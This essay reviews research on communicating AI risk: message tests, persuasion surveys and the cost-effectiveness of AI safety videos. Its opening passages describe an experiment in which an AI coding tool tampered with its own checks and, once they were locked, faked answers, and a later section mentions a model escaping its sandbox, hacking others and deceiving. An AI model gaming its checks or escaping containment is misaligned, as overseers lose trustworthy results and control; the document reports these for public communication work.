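> Companies often train AI coding tools with automatic scores. In one experiment, a tool got full marks on 8 per cent of its tasks by tampering with the checks on its work. When the researcher locked the checks, it faked correct answers more often instead. A high score can therefore make a product look more reliable than it is. A regulator could ask companies to inspect a sample of successful runs by hand.

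The official doesn't get the margin of error and can't tell that the tool faked answers by writing them directly into its code. She does learn a consequence and what she could do about it. But the experiment didn't test whether inspections would work, so the researcher is giving her own opinion when she recommends them, and she should say so in a real briefing.

A general reader might get this:

> A plumber who is paid whenever the leak alarm goes quiet can either mend the pipe or take the battery out of the alarm. Developers often train AI systems to write software in a similar way, rewarding them when an automatic check stops reporting a problem. In one experiment, a system silenced the check without fixing the problem in about 8 out of 100 jobs. Each time this works, training makes the system more likely to do it again.

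This comparison needs no technical vocabulary and still covers most of the five steps. But the plumber knows he is cheating, so it suggests a dishonesty that the experiment can't establish. More seriously, it leaves out the failed fix. A reader will think of an alarm with a sealed battery compartment and conclude that the problem is easy to solve, whereas the specialist and the official both know that sealing it led to more cheating of another kind.

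### How much accuracy to give up

Some guides to talking about AI risk put the broad idea before precision. For example, when arguing with someone who thinks the Earth is flat, it is better to say that it is round than to explain that it bulges slightly at the equator. The bulge is real, but explaining it uses up the listener's patience and doesn't affect the argument. The experiments give this view some support, since unfamiliar terms discourage readers and simpler texts seem to improve understanding.

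Other writers on AI risk warn that people who know only that AI is dangerous, and not why, may decide too soon that the danger has passed. If they expect a dangerous system to misbehave openly, they will take good behaviour in a test as proof of safety. They would then overlook a problem that worries many researchers, which is that a system might behave well only while someone is testing it.

The Center for AI Safety guide shows how easily this could happen. It reduces the core idea to two claims, that experts expect AI far smarter than humans soon and that we may be unable to control it. These are easy to remember and a speaker can expand on them, but on their own they don't explain why control would be difficult, so a listener can't judge whether a company that announces a solution has found one.

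Simple language in itself may not make readers overconfident. Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks (2025), in *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, tested with 1,192 people whether avoiding jargon makes readers too confident in their ability to judge scientific information. They didn't find this effect, which earlier work had suggested, and readers thought better of the author's integrity and goodwill when the text avoided jargon. An author can use short, common words and still include the step that makes a problem hard.

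The two sides are therefore closer than they seem, because they are mostly worried about different details. The Earth's bulge doesn't affect whether anyone thinks the Earth is flat, but the failed fix in the plumber story does affect whether a reader thinks reward hacking is solved. A sensible rule is to cut a detail only if the reader would draw the same conclusion without it. The plumber version can omit the margin of error but should keep the failed fix, which needs only one more sentence: "When the researcher sealed the battery in, the system more often put a bucket under the leak instead."

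None of these experiments tested whether a thin explanation makes people stop worrying too soon. A researcher could give 800 people the plumber story, half of them with the bucket sentence and half without. A month later, all of them would read that a company had stopped its AI system from deleting tests, and say whether that solved the problem. The standard error of the difference would be at most about 3.5 percentage points, so the experiment would usually detect a gap of 10 points. A gap of that size would be a good reason to keep the bucket sentence, even in a short post.

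## Tests of messages about AI risk

An author who can explain a risk clearly still has to decide which risk to stress, how to argue for it and whose authority to invoke. Researchers and campaigners have tested these choices since 2023, mostly on Americans. Several of them want the public to worry more about AI, so it matters who ran each test and what they compared.

### Why some people rejected the 2023 extinction statement

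In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed it. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that surveys public attitudes, found that 59 per cent of Americans agreed with the statement and 26 per cent disagreed. It then asked 1,101 other people whether they agreed and why. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* covers the 342 who disagreed.

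The most common reason, which 36 per cent of them gave, was that other problems mattered more. Some 23 per cent said that AI would not cause extinction, and 22 per cent said that it wasn't a threat yet. One person complained that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't even take dictation reliably. Fewer people said that humans would always control AI (9 per cent), that AI brought benefits (9 per cent), that it wasn't intelligent or conscious enough to do harm (5 per cent) or that the idea was science fiction (3 per cent).

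The statement probably encouraged the most common objection by comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who thinks nuclear war is far worse could still want strict rules for AI. Rethink Priorities also warns that people don't always know why they hold a view, so addressing the reason they give may not change their minds.

These answers date from 2023, and "not yet" is probably the most outdated. They still suggest that people who care more about other problems may respond better to AI risks that affect those problems, and that people who are waiting for AI to become dangerous may respond better to something it has already done.

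### Jobs and children ahead of extinction

For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 American adults on 20 and 21 October 2025 which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest. The test was run for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the Seismic Foundation as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety.

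They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent saw four random messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and did this 15 times. A simple score for a message is

score = (B − W)/N,

where B is how often people picked it as the most compelling, W is how often they picked it as the least, and N is how often they saw it. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons did moderately well, and those about existential risk did worst.

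Each of the 18 messages appeared about 3,500 times, so their ranking should be fairly reliable. But every question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores average zero however persuasive the messages are as a group. The test therefore can't show that a message about jobs would get anyone to act, or that one about extinction would put anyone off.

Three messages are also a small sample of the possible messages about a theme. One message about mental health, in which AI is a good therapist until it makes the speaker doubt what is real, lowered the average for its theme. A badly written message could have done the same to existential risk. Existential risk also came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the abstract puts it last "across all demographics".

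Job loss may be a worse theme for campaigners than its score suggests. People in focus groups cared deeply about their jobs, but they rarely saw the threat to those jobs as political and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Scores for messages about children varied least, and people in both parties care about the subject.

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail. People defend themselves against reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. All three are plausible, but the researchers acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence for them in the case of AI.

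They recommend starting with harms that people already recognise and steering the resulting pressure towards rules that also cover catastrophes. Anger about chatbots' part in teenage suicides, for example, could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability. They admit that it could also lead only to age limits and parental controls. Our researcher would have some trouble following this advice, because her count of deleted tests has little to do with children, and presenting it as a threat to jobs would stretch her result.

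### Present harms and existential risk

This strategy uses everyday harms to win support for rules on catastrophic ones. Critics of existential-risk campaigns worry that talk of catastrophe distracts people from everyday harms. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the critics' argument into steps. Critics say that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy discussions, and lets companies keep the debate on the future, and that these effects distract people from present harms. The paper questions each step. Executives might be prominent for other reasons, and extra investment needn't make anyone neglect current problems. Many people who warn about existential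 risk also care about present harms, which adds to the case for oversight now.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about existential risks distracts individual people from AI's present harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. They randomly assigned people to read five news headlines with short summaries on one topic: existential risks, present harms or AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines.

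The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently lower concern about present harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, which people already considered more likely than catastrophes. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk did rate the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. It didn't appear again in the larger third experiment, so it was probably due to chance.

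Another survey also suggests that most people don't take sides in this dispute. For *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)*, Jamie E and Moss (2025) surveyed about 5,600 American adults for Rethink Priorities between February and April 2025. About half of them rated statements about AI on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). A statement of concern about problems such as biased algorithms and privacy averaged 1.4, and a version that put these problems ahead of more speculative dangers averaged 1.0. People who agreed with either version were more likely to agree that AI poses a significant danger to humanity.

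These results count against the idea that a reader has a fixed supply of worry, but they don't settle the dispute. A survey respondent can rate two problems highly, while a regulator with a small staff or an editor with one front page has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaving open how existential warnings affect funding, regulation and the choice of experts. An independent researcher writing for the public can probably mention both kinds of harm without reducing concern about either, but may have to choose one when briefing an official who has only half an hour.

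### A real incident as a bridge

One way to cover both present and future harms is to use a real event to move from one to the other. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the message-testing firm Engagious, describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to a script to show how they are reacting. Engagious doesn't state how many people took part or who paid for the work.

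In both rounds, the script began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. In July, the next part gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with the story of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its "sandbox" (the closed environment meant to contain it), hacked others and used deception. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, the dangers they had dismissed as scaremongering in July now seemed real.

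The change between rounds is only suggestive, because Engagious also rewrote other parts of the script. For example, it admitted that AI risk sounds like Hollywood, and it replaced a weak claim that AI makes people dumber with a stronger one that AI is dehumanising. The August groups may also have contained more people who were inclined to worry, which could easily happen with only a few focus groups. An experiment that changed only the incident would be much better evidence.

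Still, the finding fits the objections from 2023, when many people said that AI wasn't dangerous yet. It may also help explain why warnings of extinction do badly. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss an awkward case for their theory, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which changed opinions about nuclear weapons by showing a nuclear war. They reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War. But their reply suggests that people can face a message about mass death if the danger seems real to them, in which case fear of death would be a smaller obstacle than the lack of an example.

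The July groups also supported specific rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government tests of AI systems, compulsory incident reporting and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Conservatives were more willing to accept measures like these than "more regulation" in general. An author who wants one of these rules may not need to persuade anybody that AI could end humanity. Incident reporting, for example, would be useful even if the worst incidents turned out to be minor.

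A small incident can support a small claim. Our researcher's count describes what a system did, so nobody can dismiss it as a prediction. But to argue from deleted tests to human extinction, she will need to explain the steps in between, some of which a reader of the Hugging Face story can work out from the story itself.

### How far arguments move people's estimates

In two tests, researchers asked people for their p(doom), the field's shorthand for the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe, gave them arguments, and then asked again.

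On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department for 35, and took questions for another 13. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) report 89 attendees' estimates of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. The median rose from 50 per cent before the event to 70 per cent afterwards.

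The rise in the median exaggerates how much people's answers changed. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 per cent. Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each range, so the median could only jump from one midpoint to another. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times.

There was no control group, so it is hard to separate the effect of the arguments from any wish to please the speaker after his hour-long talk. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Before it began, 93 per cent already agreed with the 2023 extinction statement, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left because they were unconvinced.

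Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. But Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when people who had just learned a lot might have underestimated how much they knew before.

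AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by Katja Grace and Nathan Young (September 2024), reports less favourable results. They surveyed about 570 Americans in four polls, with 500 people in the main one. Each person read one of eleven arguments. In the main poll, 20 per cent raised their estimates, 15 per cent lowered them and 65 per cent didn't change them. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 per cent, which presumably means percentage points. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large between rises and falls about 6 per cent of the time.

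One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. Grace and Young presented it as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It ranked third from bottom at raising estimates, but third from top when people rated how compelling the arguments were. Each argument must have had fewer than 50 readers on average, so the exact ranks mean little. Even so, the difference is a reason to be careful with any test that relies on what people call compelling, including the one that favoured messages about jobs and children.

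AI Impacts studies the future of AI, and critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object to its focus on existential risk. In this case, Grace and Young published results awkward for people who share that focus, and called their survey "small and scrappy".

### The effect of counterarguments

In their first poll, Grace and Young listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people who took part, 21 lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 didn't change them. If rises and falls had been equally likely, a split as uneven as 21 to seven would occur only about once in 80 polls. In later rounds, Grace and Young removed the counterarguments, and estimates rose overall. But they didn't randomly assign people to see counterarguments or not, so other differences between the rounds may have contributed to the change.

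*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) gives a typical argument and counterargument. The argument is that AI will speed up the development of other dangerous technologies and put them within reach of more people. One counterargument it lists is that inventing a catastrophic technology doesn't make it very likely that anyone will use it. A reader who finds this counterargument reasonable and sees no answer to it may well lower her estimate of the risk, and doing so can be rational.

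At Harvard, estimates rose even though Kestin raised objections, such as the possibility that language models are easier to align because they learn from human writing. The most likely explanation is that Soares could respond to each objection, whereas the counterarguments in the poll went unanswered. The audiences were also very different. One reader of the AI Impacts post suggested adding a reply after each counterargument, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

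An author who leaves out objections may shift readers' views more at first, but they will meet those objections elsewhere, probably without her reply. She is better off answering the strongest one. If she can't, she should probably lower her own estimate of the risk.

### Short readings for specialists and the public

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested short readings on people who work in AI. The ERA Fellowship, a Cambridge programme for AI safety research, funded the study. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Each respondent read one of four texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a *WIRED* article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Respondents rated their agreement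 with nine statements before and after reading, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

Concern rose slightly after people read the warnings, but Field couldn't distinguish the change from chance. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text. If their changes had a standard deviation of 0.8 points on the five-point scale, the standard error of the difference between two texts would be about 0.24, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of a third of a point. Concern also had limited room to rise, since 77 per cent already agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

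Field suggests that unfamiliarity explains some of the specialists' scepticism. Of those surveyed, 63 per cent knew next to nothing about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. People who knew more about it were less likely to call the risks overstated. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about safety, and the sample included safety researchers, so this correlation doesn't show that explaining the concept would change anyone's mind.

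Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, got a much more encouraging result from the public. In a pilot study that he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, 100 Americans each spent about three minutes reading one of four short texts. Afterwards, 79 per cent said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks. Wilson recruited 20 of the participants from his friends and family, and paid $125.71 to recruit the other 80 online.

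Wilson asked people after they read how the text had affected them, but didn't ask how concerned they were beforehand. The study's purpose was obvious, so they may have guessed which answer he hoped for. He also cites an effect size of 0.228 as evidence that the texts shifted concern moderately. That figure measures how much the four texts differed from each other, not how far reading changed anyone's views, and chance could explain those differences.

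His comparison of the texts still offers a hint for future work. A story about humans gradually losing control of AI scored highest, while an explanation of how AI systems take their goals literally, with examples of reward hacking, scored lowest. Our researcher may therefore need to explain their subject within a story.

### Why the results seem to clash

Much of the apparent disagreement among these tests comes from differences in what they compared and measured. Warnings about catastrophe appeared to repel people in some tests, barely affect them in others, and persuade most of them within minutes in still others.

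| Test | Participants | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 American adults | 18 messages with each other | Choice of most and least compelling |
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 Americans and Britons | Random headlines or none | Ratings of risks |
| Engagious | Liberals and conservatives, number not stated | July script with August script | Dial reactions and discussion |
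| Kestin and Soares | 89 people at a talk | Same people before the talk | Estimated probability |
| AI Impacts | About 570 Americans | Same people before reading, plus a decoy | Estimated probability |
| Field | 111 AI specialists | Random readings, one unrelated to the risk | Agreement with nine statements |
| Wilson | 100 Americans | Four random readings | Self-reported change |

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters conducted from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Of those polled, 27 per cent said that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. About nine in ten of those who expected extinction left AI out of their top two. A message about existential risk can therefore do badly in a test of what would make people act even if many people believe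 it, and a talk can raise people's estimates of the risk without leading any of them to write to a legislator.

People also report more change than their before-and-after answers show. Wilson found that 79 per cent said they had become more concerned. When AI Impacts asked for the same number twice, 20 per cent raised it, and even after an hour with Soares only 33 per cent did. People who find a text interesting may say that it affected them because that seems polite, or because it reminded them of a worry they already had. The questions also differ in other ways, but the gap is large enough to make self-reported change a poor guide to measured change.

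Some of the remaining differences are probably due to whether people hear objections and whether anyone answers them. The audience also matters, because a specialist who has already thought about the subject has less reason than a newcomer to change her mind after five minutes of reading.

None of these teams reported checking whether a shift lasted beyond the session. The longest gap between two measurements of the same people was about an hour, at Harvard. A 1.3-point rise that lasted for years might matter more than a 20-point rise that disappeared within days, and an author can't learn from these tests which to expect.

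### Who delivers the warning

Campaigners often cite famous scientists and company heads who are worried about AI, but tests give this approach limited support. In the AI Impacts survey, the argument from expert opinion was the worst at raising people's estimates of the chance of extinction. One reader plausibly suggested that this was because the argument mentioned experts who put the chance at around 5 per cent. People had started with a median estimate of 11 per cent and an average of 24 per cent, so the experts' figure may have sounded reassuring.

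People may also distrust warnings from the heads of AI companies. In a 2025 survey for the Seismic Foundation across five countries, 42 per cent of people thought AI developers didn't have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33 per cent thought they did. A warning from a company head can also sound like an advertisement for how powerful the company's product is. Either reason could explain why conservatives in the July dial tests were unmoved by Musk, Altman and Amodei, though liberals found them fairly convincing.

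The specialists in Field's experiment rated Russell's text the most plausible and convincing of the four. Russell is a respected computer scientist, but his text also differed from the others, so his reputation may have had nothing to do with the ratings. Hou and colleagues' use of Geoffrey Hinton's warnings has the same problem.

None of these tests presented the same warning under different names, as the journal experiments did with papers, and none included an unknown researcher as a messenger. They therefore provide no direct evidence of how the public would react to a warning from a researcher with no employer. People might dismiss her because she has no credentials, or trust her more because she has no commercial interest in the issue.

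She could find out fairly cheaply. Wilson paid about $1.57 for each person he recruited online, so recruiting 1,000 people would cost around $1,600. Half could read her account of the deleted tests under the name of a university professor and half under that of an independent researcher, if both had agreed to put their names to it. If the study measured whether readers believed the account, the standard error of the difference between the two groups would be at most 3.2 percentage points.

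Until someone runs such a test, an unknown author has some reason to build her message around an event rather than an authority. The Hugging Face story seemed to persuade conservatives whom three of the industry's most famous figures had failed to convince, and anyone can tell it. Her own experiment is harder to use this way because readers can't check it against news coverage.

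## What video makers and lawmaker briefings report about reach and effect

One YouTube video about AI risk has 8.9 million views, far more than the total number of people in all the message tests. Its makers know how long viewers watched, but not what they thought beforehand or did afterwards. Campaigners who brief lawmakers reach far fewer people, but they can see whether a lawmaker then signs a statement or gives a speech. Most figures on both kinds of work come from the people who did it.

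### Minutes of attention per dollar

Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to compare what different channels achieve for their money. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute, which is a minute that somebody spends watching, multiplied by three judgements about its value:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = V · L · w · Qa · Qf · Qm

V is the number of views, L is the video's length in minutes, and w is the average share of the video that people watch. Qa rates the audience, and is 1 for a person picked at random from the world and higher for people with more influence or more chance of joining the field. Qf rates how well the video gets an important message across, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. If a funder would trade four minutes of a video for one minute of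 Miles's, that video's Qf is 0.25. Qm runs from −1 to 1 and rates how closely the message matches what the funder wants viewers to hear.

Abramovitch and Chen then divide by the cost. They count unpaid work at a market wage and subtract the channel's income from advertisements and sponsors.

A reader applied the method to *Writing Doom*, Suzy Shepherd's 27-minute film about AI that far exceeds human abilities. It had 507,000 views, and the reader assumed that the average viewer watched a third of it. That gives 507,000 × 27 × ⅓ = 4,563,000 minutes of viewing. The reader didn't know what the film cost, so he used the $20,000 prize it won, which gives 228 minutes per dollar before any quality weights.

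Every term in the formula is multiplied or divided, so an error in one of them changes the answer in proportion.

| Assumption changed | Minutes per dollar |
|---|---|
| None | 228 |
| Viewers watch 12% of the film | 82 |
| Viewers watch 40% of the film | 274 |
| The film cost $10,000 | 456 |
| The film cost $100,000, including Shepherd's time | 46 |
| The three weights multiply to 0.2 | 46 |
| The three weights multiply to 12 | 2,738 |

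These alternatives are all plausible. Michaël Trazzi, who makes interviews and short clips about AI safety, said that viewers watched about 40 per cent of one of his good 12-minute videos but an average of 12 per cent of his most popular podcasts. Abramovitch and Chen gave the weights of 0.2 and 12 to real channels. The film yields about 3 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar under all the pessimistic assumptions and about 6,600 under all the optimistic ones.

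Abramovitch and Chen conclude that good channels produce 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. They estimate that a dollar buys about 8 unadjusted minutes of YouTube advertising, or 10 minutes of somebody's time at the world's average wage. A large error in these estimates could easily change the ranking of the channels, but it would probably still leave a successful channel ahead of advertising.

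They also have a stake in the answer. Chen's organisation, Manifund, funds AI safety videos, and he said in his introduction for Manifund's newsletter that it might fund more, perhaps through a fellowship for video makers. Mox's *The Creator Fellowship* advertises such a programme by promising about 120 viewer-minutes for each dollar.

### The ranking and the weights

Drew Spartz's channel AI Species and the interview podcast *Cognitive Revolution* ranked highest after weighting. The animated explainer channel Rational Animations ranked eighth with or without the weights. On the day the ranking appeared, a reader, Michael Dickens, recalculated it using views instead of minutes. The last column below is calculated from his figures, with 1 as the average of the ten channels.

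| Channel | Format | Views per dollar | Minutes per dollar, relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in Context | Explainer | 36 | 2.5 |
| AI Species | Explainers | 35 | 2.4 |
| Cognitive Revolution | Podcast | 23 | 1.7 |
| Future of Life Institute | Podcast | 35 | 1.2 |
| The AI Risk Network | Podcast | 8 | 1.0 |
| The Inside View (Trazzi) | Podcast | 7 | 0.4 |
| Robert Miles | Explainers | 7 | 0.2 |
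| Rational Animations | Animation | 5 | 0.2 |
| Doom Debates | Podcast | 1 | 0.1 |
| Trazzi's TikTok account | Short clips | 217 | 0.1 |

Without weights, Miles ranks near the bottom, at about 32 minutes per dollar. Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a weight of 12, the highest of any channel, which raises the figure to about 379 weighted minutes per dollar.

That weight is based largely on an informal poll. Over three days, Abramovitch asked roughly 50 people some version of "Who is your favourite AI safety video maker?", and all of them named Miles first. Three people also told him they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos. He met about 46 of the 50 at Mox, a venue in San Francisco, or at a regular social event, and messaged the other four.

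Trazzi objected that anyone who had followed the subject for long would think of Miles, because for years he had been almost the only person making this kind of video. Another problem is that the poll suggests that people around the AI safety scene in San Francisco know Miles, but the weight is supposed to describe the people who watch him. If 1,000 people in the field all watched Miles and he had a million viewers, everyone Abramovitch asked would name him, but people in the field would be only 0.1% of his audience. Abramovitch's better argument is that many of Miles's viewers come from Computerphile, a channel about computer science, and are probably young people with technical interests.

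Trazzi also disputed the weights that Abramovitch and Chen had given his YouTube channel (0.2) and his TikTok clips (0.1), and proposed 2.7 and 1.0 instead. Neel Nanda agreed that 0.2 was unreasonable for the YouTube channel but doubted that anything on TikTok deserved the fidelity score of 0.9 that Trazzi had first claimed, and Trazzi halved that score. The two weights for the YouTube channel differed by a factor of more than 13, even though both came from people who knew it well. Abramovitch had expected such disagreement and published the spreadsheet so that people could enter their own weights.

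The supposedly factual inputs were almost as unreliable. Abramovitch had estimated Miles's costs at $1 million and the viewing time of his videos at 31.6 million minutes. Miles replied that his grants totaled perhaps $300,000, a figure he got from an AI research tool, and that his own channel had 46 million minutes of viewing time. His appearances on Computerphile added roughly another 97 million. He calculated that the estimate had understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12 to 15. Chen answered that the $1 million was meant to include the salary Miles had given up. Including it is fair, but requires guessing that salary.

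Subtracting revenue from costs can also distort the score. *Cognitive Revolution* cost about $750,000 and earned about $500,000, so its score is based on a net cost of $250,000. If it had earned $740,000, the same viewing would have scored 25 times as high, and if it had broken even, the formula would have required dividing by zero. Abramovitch admits that the podcast somewhat breaks his formulas. Subtracting revenue makes sense for a funder, because a channel that pays for itself needs no donations, but it makes the score a poor measure of how well the videos hold attention.

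### Whether a minute is the right thing to count

Jeff Kaufman, another reader, said he would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long, in-depth video. The hour scores higher under the formula, with 240 million viewer-minutes to 200 million. Abramovitch wasn't sure which he preferred, but he was fairly confident he would choose the hour if five or six million people watched it. He thinks the value of extra minutes falls only slightly, since hardly anyone acts on a clip of less than a minute.

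Dickens thinks the value of each additional minute watched falls off steeply, and suggested using the logarithm of the minutes. Scoring a viewer who watches m minutes as ln(1 + m) gives 1.10 for two minutes and 4.11 for an hour. By that measure, Kaufman's short introduction beats the hour by almost seven to one. When ranked by views instead of minutes, Trazzi's TikTok account also goes from last place to first, far ahead of the rest. As Kaufman pointed out, the finding that short clips are poor value therefore comes mostly from the choice of unit.

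Spartz noted that advertisers and sponsors pay 10 to 100 times less for a view of a short clip than of a long video, which suggests that short clips have little influence on what viewers do. Applying that discount to Trazzi's 217 views per dollar leaves 2 to 22 views per dollar, well below the 36 for AI in Context. But advertisers pay to get customers, and a viewer might still first learn that AI systems can cheat on their tests from a clip that sells nothing.

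The right length also depends on the message. Our researcher could use a 20-second video to show a system deleting its tests, but she would need several minutes to explain to a newcomer, step by step, why more training can make this more common.

A more basic objection is that people can watch a video without understanding it or acting on it. Percy argued that YouTube provides no data on learning, so the estimate really measures the cost of views. He makes interactive training videos and so has an interest in saying this, but he is right about the data. Another reader compared counting viewer-minutes to counting the bed nets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents. Abramovitch accepted that funders want to buy thought, career changes, protests or letters to government, but defended viewing time as an imperfect stand-in for engagement. It is a reasonable measure for comparing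 similar videos, but much less so for comparing a technical interview with a cartoon.

The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which informs the public about existential risks mainly through newspapers and magazines, said that surveys showed an average of 22 per cent of people changing their minds after seeing its articles or videos. He estimated the total at about 1.8 million people, but this relies mostly on circulation figures, which he thinks may be too high. Survey participants read the article because they were asked to, while most people who buy a newspaper skip most of it.

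### Expensive channels and new ones

Trazzi was surprised that Rational Animations ranked so low, because he thinks its production is among the best on the list. Abramovitch replied that it had spent more than all the other channels combined. Rational Animations told him it had received about $4.4 million in grants, and any channel that spends that much needs an enormous audience to rank well when viewing is divided by cost.

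This doesn't show that the money was wasted, because animation costs a lot up front but people can watch it for years, and a ranking made in September 2025 counts only the viewing up to then. Abramovitch also calculated average cost-effectiveness, but funders mainly need to know what the next dollar would buy. A channel with a trained team and a large following might make its next video much more cheaply than its first.

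The host of *Doom Debates*, a new channel, argued that his show should get credit for the chance that it grows. Abramovitch refused because every video maker would argue for a flattering growth rate, and he preferred to count what had already happened. His rule is easier to apply fairly, but it favours channels that have had longer to find an audience.

As one reader noted, the list also omits channels that failed to find an audience. This is probably the most serious gap for an independent researcher considering starting a channel. If nine out of ten new channels spend as much as the one that succeeds but attract almost no viewers, the average return on starting one is about a tenth of the figure in the table.

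### AI in Context

AI in Context is a video channel that 80,000 Hours launched in 2025. In a review published that December, the organisation gave unusually full figures for the channel's first two long videos. The first dramatised AI 2027, a published scenario in which AI development goes badly wrong. The second was about Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, calling itself "MechaHitler".

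| | AI 2027 | MechaHitler |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost, including staff time | About $160,000 | About $174,000 |
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share watched | 29% | 35% |
| Reported cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |

In Abramovitch and Chen's units, this is about 525 unadjusted minutes per dollar for the first video and 144 for the second. The same team made both on similar budgets, so the subject and luck seem to have made a large difference. Before the first video came out, the team expected it to get 15,000 to 50,000 views. With 50,000 views and the same average watch time, it would have produced only about 3 minutes per dollar, less than the 8 that advertising buys.

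The review credits the topic, the cinematic style, the presenter and constant testing of titles and thumbnails. These are the makers' own explanations, and two videos are too few to separate one cause from another. An independent researcher would lack some of the makers' advantages, such as a producer with a film background and a newsletter sent to 500,000 people.

A recommendation from a famous person may do little to increase a video's views. Hank Green, a very popular video maker, urged his followers to watch the second video twice. The review found no noticeable rise in its views, though Green may have brought in subscribers. This is only one case, but tweeting about papers has similarly small effects.

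The organisation is unsure how much an hour of viewing is worth, and estimates it at between 1/300 and 1/3 of the value of an hour spent reading its website. It values viewing less because viewers are less likely to be the people it hopes to reach, and because watching takes less effort than reading. However, most viewers wouldn't otherwise have come across the organisation.

Across that range, the first video produced the equivalent of an hour's reading for between about $0.33 and $33, and the second for between $1.17 and $117. The review argues that even the pessimistic figure compares well with the organisation's other programmes, but it doesn't give their costs. The range reflects uncertainty only about how much viewers' attention is worth, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that it has no good data on who is watching or whether they change their behaviour.

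### Emails sent and careers changed

In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025), Trazzi proposes counting what viewers do. He multiplies views by the three quality weights and by the share of viewers who take the requested action. His main example is the small channel Siliconversations, which released a video in May 2025 showing that viewers could email their representatives about AI in 17 seconds with a tool built by the campaign group ControlAI. The video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views.

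Rational Animations also made a video with ControlAI, and it got 1.4 million views. From talking to people at both organisations, Trazzi believes that it produced many fewer emails than the Siliconversations video. Even 2,000 emails would be one for every 700 views. He thinks Siliconversations did better because its whole video was about sending the email, whereas other videos put a link below a general discussion of risk.

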